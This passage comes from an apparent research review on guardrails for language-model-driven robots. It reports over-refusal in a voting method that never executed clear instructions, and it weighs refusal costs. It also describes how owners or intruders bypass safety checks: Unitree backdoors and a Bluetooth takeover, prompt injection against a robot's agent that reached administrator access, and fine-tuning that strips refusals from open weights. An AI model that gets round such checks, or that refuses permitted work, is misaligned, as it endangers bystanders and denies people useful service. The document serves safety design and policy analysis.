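With the example's figures (one attack in 1,000, d = 95% and f = 3%), the guardrail is worth having only if H is at least 32 times B. That seems likely if H is an injury and B is a late parcel, but it is much less clear if H is a broken vase. If 10% of plans are unsafe, the guardrail is worth having even if H is only a third of B.

CATWAY applies the same idea to each instruction. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and then chooses whether to execute it, ask a question or refuse, whichever has the lowest expected cost. These are its default costs for clear and unsafe instructions:

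| Action | Instruction is clear | Instruction is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, the average penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. To minimise this penalty, the robot executes when p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuses when p is below 40%, and asks in between. If the penalty for an unsafe act is 5 instead of 20, the robot executes above 75%, and if it is 100, only above about 99%. Doubling the penalty for refusing a clear instruction lowers the refusal threshold from 40% to 22%, so the robot asks instead of refusing when p is between those values.

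Derner fitted the method on household instructions, then tested it on new household instructions, a production cell, a mobile robot and an outside smart-home benchmark. The method executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions its average cost was 0.28 per item, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs, and an unguarded agent. In the new settings its cost was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. Each decision took eleven model responses instead of one. The tests used three small models and covered decisions about text, without moving a robot.

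One of Derner's results shows that a cautious rule can easily make a robot useless. A simpler version of the method asked the model the same question ten times and used only the vote. For two of the six model configurations, it never executed a clear instruction. The vote was often unanimous, so many different instructions received the same probability of being clear. If past unanimous votes had been right 90% of the time, for example, that probability would be below the required 95%, and the robot would ask about all of them. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem, because clear instructions could then score higher than doubtful ones.

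The operator chooses the costs, which Derner calls a preference rather than an estimate. In the default table, an unsafe act is only five times as bad as refusing a clear instruction. That ratio would not justify the 3% guardrail above if attacks were the only danger. A single table is also too crude for a robot that carries both parcels and knives. A designer could set separate costs for each kind of action and accept more over-blocking where a mistake could injure someone.

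Dantas and colleagues suggest a similar division, with hard blocks for severe violations detected with high confidence and early warnings for the rest. They cite ProbGuard, which predicts violations from records of past runs. In household tasks, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agent completed 80.4% of the tasks. None of the studies they reviewed compares that approach with hard blocking on the same tasks.

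## Keeping the check in place when the owner controls the robot

An owner who finds a guardrail too strict can try to switch it off. None of the attackers in RoboGuard's tests could do that, because every plan they obtained still went through the check. Someone with administrator access to the robot's computer can stop the checking program, edit its rules or map, or send commands to the motors without going through it. RoboGuard's attack success rates don't apply to this person, who doesn't have to submit plans to the check.

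An owner can bypass a guardrail if the robot can move without the guardrail's approval. Whether it can depends on where the check runs, who can change the software there, and whether the motors accept commands from anywhere else.

### Who gets administrator access

Buyers of research robots usually get administrator access, because they want to write their own software. Consumer and humanoid robots tend to be more closed, but outsiders have repeatedly found ways in. Much of the published evidence concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the company had left a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in one of its robots. Unitree replied that newer models, such as the Go2 and the company's humanoids, were unaffected.

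That September, two researchers disclosed a different flaw that does affect the Go2, along with the B2, G1 and H1. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without anyone's help. The flaw affects all four models because they share firmware, the software built into the machine. The entry for *CVE-2025-35027* in the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, traces all Unitree firmware to a single codebase.

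In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, in the G1 EDU, the version for developers. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme worked for about three months on the robot's Bluetooth, firmware and phone app, and on Unitree's cloud service. One route gave him administrator access to the computer that controls walking. The Hacker News could not verify any firmware release that fixes the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), although Laflamme said Unitree had patched the cloud service's check on who owns a robot.

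In a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao report that they gained administrator access to a Unitree robot, starting with only the ability to talk to it. They attacked its language-model agent with prompt injection, which is text that a model wrongly treats as an order. A designer should therefore run the planner under an account that has no control over the guardrail.

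These are demonstrations by researchers, mostly on one company's products, and they concern access in general, not the removal of a guardrail. But they show that a stranger may have the same control over a robot as its owner. Research on defences has largely overlooked this route. Liu and colleagues found that studies concentrate on checking actions and give little attention to the middleware and networks that carry commands between a robot's programs.

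### Five places to run the check

| Where the check runs | Who can switch it off | What fails offline | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program beside the planner | Anyone with administrator access | Only parts that call a remote model | Little, as it needs no new hardware |
| Maker's cloud | The maker, or an owner who runs another planner locally | The whole check | Servers, delay, and sending images and maps to the maker |
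| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the signing key, or exploits a flaw | Nothing | Security updates for as long as people use the robot |
| Separate safety controller | Someone who can reprogram or rewire it | Nothing | A second computer, often with its own sensors, and certification |
| Protected hardware | The maker, or someone who replaces the parts that obey it | Nothing | Specialised engineering and little room for large models |

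RoboGuard runs beside the planner, which is cheap and suits a laboratory. Its specification writer relied on a model on OpenAI's servers. If the connection dropped, RoboGuard could keep enforcing its existing constraints but couldn't write a new one for a person who appeared afterwards. An owner can avoid this by using a local model, but anyone with administrator access could still stop RoboGuard entirely.

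The owner can't alter a check that runs in the maker's cloud, but can disconnect the robot and use a different planner. Network delay also rules out running motion filters in the cloud, since some arms need a new command every 0.05 seconds. A cloud service also puts all the robots at risk at once. Qu and colleagues report that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. If the maker closes the service, every robot must either stop or run unchecked.

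With signed firmware, the robot's processor checks a cryptographic signature at start-up and loads only software that the maker has signed. This stops an ordinary owner from editing the safety check. But a signature proves only where the software came from, so firmware with a serious flaw can still have a valid signature. Signing also means that nobody else can fix the software if the maker stops supporting the robot.

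A separate safety controller is a small computer between the planner's computer and the motors. The owner can replace the planner without changing the safety controller, so this is the most natural arrangement for a robot that developers will program. The controller also has to be separate on the network. Laflamme's Bluetooth route reached the G1 EDU's walking computer, so an intruder could also have reached a filter running there.

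Protected hardware is a sealed part of a processor, or a separate chip, that stores secrets where the rest of the computer can't read them. It could hold a small checker that signs each approved command, and the motor controllers would reject commands without a valid signature. An administrator could still give the checker a false map, because the checker gets its information from outside the protected hardware. AuthGuard-R's signed missions have a similar limit, since they protect against everyone except the person who holds the key.

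None of these designs stops an owner who is willing to replace the electronics. A realistic goal is to make the check hard to remove and to leave evidence if someone removes it.

### A safety controller without a language model

Huang and Zhang's team built a separate controller of this kind from two inexpensive computer boards, described in Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*. They use a language model only during design, to help turn a safety standard into a formula that engineers then verify. While the robot works, ordinary code enforces the formula:

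d(t) ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset.

Here d(t) is the distance between the person and the robot, v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, and T_stop is the time from camera exposure to decision. The last term, d_offset, is 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. With v_max at 2 m/s, a braking distance of 0.2 m and the longest measured T_stop, 57.66 milliseconds, the person has to be at least 0.42 m away. The robot stops if anyone comes closer than this limit and slows down if anyone enters a wider zone around it.

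Each board has its own memory, storage, power supply and watchdog, a timer that acts if the software freezes. The boards process the camera images independently and monitor each other. The planner is not involved in the decision, so jailbreaking it has no effect on the formula.

The team injected faults to see how quickly the boards noticed:

| Fault | Time to detect |
|---|---|
| The chip that runs the vision model hangs | 2 ms |
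| The power supply sags | 38 ms |
| One board stops sending its regular signal | 52 ms |
| A sensor fails | 2,010 ms |

The last figure is high because the designers chose a two-second threshold to avoid false alarms. A person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2 m/s would close 4 m in that time, so safety depends on the other board's perception still working properly. Restarting a board after a severe fault takes about 40 seconds, during which there is no backup.

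The design aims to meet Category 3 of ISO 13849, a standard for safety controls. Category 3 requires that no single fault disable the protection. Huang and colleagues do not claim certification. The longest response time they report comes from 10,000 cycles, only about six minutes of operation at 35 milliseconds per cycle, so a slower response could still occur.

Protection against single faults also doesn't guarantee protection against an owner. The two boards are symmetric, so someone who can change the software on one can presumably change it on both. Huang and colleagues test hardware and software failures but not deliberate tampering.

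Their controller also enforces only distance. They tested software for recognising unusual objects and dangerous behaviour, which scored an average of 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, where guessing gives 0.5. On one set of objects it scored 0.45. This software ran on a workstation, so a rule such as "don't carry a knife towards a child" would still depend on software that the owner can more easily change.

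### What open weights change

Anyone can download the weights of models such as OpenVLA and π0.5 and run or retrain them without the developer's involvement. The developer can't withdraw or update those copies. An owner can also replace a planner that refuses harmful requests with one that doesn't.

Refusals that come from training often don't survive further training. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues showed this for text models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and harmless data also weakened them, though less. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested methods meant to make refusals withstand retraining, and some failed after small changes to the attack.

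The finding about harmless data matters most for robots, because owners commonly fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations from their own arm. An owner could weaken the model's safety training this way without meaning to, and the model may also lose resistance it gained from adversarial training. These studies used chat models, so they don't show how much a VLA would lose. The loss may be smaller, since models refuse far fewer harmful requests when controlling robots than when responding in text.

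An outside check does not rely on the planner's refusals, so RoboGuard could check a replacement planner's plans against the same constraints. But some filters depend on the model. KNOWS reads certain attention heads in π0.5. Retraining π0.5 could change what those heads respond to, and a different VLA would need a new search for suitable heads. VLPSA avoids this problem because it doesn't read the VLA's attention.

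### What EU machinery law requires

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), includes rules on tampering. It will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Makers will not have a period in which they can choose between the two, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. Robots placed on the EU market before that date have to meet the older directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains.

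The regulation's section on "protection against corruption" sets several duties:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.
- The maker must identify the software and data on which the machine's safety compliance depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
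- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An owner is arguably not a third party, but control systems must prevent operators from changing settings where this could create a hazard, and protective devices must not be easy to bypass. Words such as "adequately" and "easy" do not specify how much protection is required. A European standard, prEN 50742, is meant to help, but Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes it as still under development. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements.

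The rule on lost connections matters more for a check that runs in the cloud. If the network fails, protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command, so a robot that kept operating without the check would not comply. The robot also must not drop anything it is holding.

These duties concern health and safety, so they would cover a filter that slows an arm near a person but probably not RoboGuard's rule against secretly watching someone. The machinery rules would therefore give an owner less reason to leave that rule on. The regulation also excludes aircraft, machines specially designed for military or police use, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and some household appliances. It is unclear whether a domestic humanoid would count as one of those appliances.

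The rules on AI in machinery changed again in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) removed machinery from the part of the AI Act under which the rules for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission will instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, according to a UK government memorandum held by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* reports that the Commission has until August 2028 to do this, and argues that the delay leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime.

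That criticism is fair for matters such as the quality of training data, but the Machinery Regulation already has some rules for machines whose behaviour evolves. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and their makers must enable a record of safety decisions that is kept for a year.

### Who is responsible after a change

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the maker's duties for the affected machine, including assessing its risks and declaring that it complies. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also call for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

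If a hospital removes a robot's speed filter and the robot then needs a laser scanner wired into its safety controls, the hospital would probably count as the manufacturer. A person who did the same to their own robot at home would not, because the regulation exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for private use. Replacing the planner but keeping the speed filter may not count as a substantial modification. A maker that sells a documented developer mode might struggle to argue that it didn't foresee changes made through that mode.

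The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, uses a different test. According to Springlex's *Article 22 Other cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply* (2024), which reproduces the text, someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they also make it available on the market. A hospital that alters its own robots would therefore not qualify, unlike a company that sells altered ones. The act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

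The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for injuries, includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer. An injured person would still have to establish what changed and when. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety-software versions and interventions to be kept for five years, but only to show authorities that the machine complies, so the injured person may not have access to it.

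### Locks or access

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block its aircraft from entering zones around airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot got permission. In January 2025 it replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, after a similar change in parts of Europe. DJI argued that the operator is ultimately responsible for a flight. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, objected that there was good evidence the locks had improved safety. US law had not required the locks, so DJI could remove them with an update. A robot maker could do the same with a check that only it controls.

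Makers and regulators who want locks can argue that they protect bystanders. A nurse in the corridor never agreed to the removal of the speed filter, and one person's modification can spread online to thousands of robots. Makers also have a commercial reason, since they may have to defend a product that someone else has changed. Social Europe argues that responsibility should stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, and not pass to workers. Its example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. A lock could help show that the driver had not altered the brake, if the machine also keeps a record that investigators can read.

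One argument for allowing access is that outside researchers disclosed the Bluetooth takeover and the weaknesses in the G1. Locks that made their work harder could have left those flaws for someone less careful to find. If the maker issues no fix, an owner with access can at least disable the affected feature. Authorities can ask an importer for the relevant source code, but independent researchers usually have to work from the robot itself. The Machinery Regulation also provides some support for access, because it requires that, where applicable, users can test a machine's safety functions with the equipment they need.

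Owners may also need to adjust a safety filter to their own site, since no single default suits every task and layout, as Bao and colleagues argue. If the maker locks the settings, owners may be unable to correct a fault in them.

One compromise would let owners change the planner, the task rules and the map, but keep speed limits and the emergency stop in a separate controller. That controller would accept changes only from someone standing beside the robot, and would record each one. Owners could lower a speed limit freely. The strength of a CBF filter is harder to handle this way, because a stronger reaction isn't always safer. The controller could require the robot to pass a set of test movements at that site before accepting new filter settings. Each test would take an engineer's time, and a new shelf or a different task could make the result out of date.
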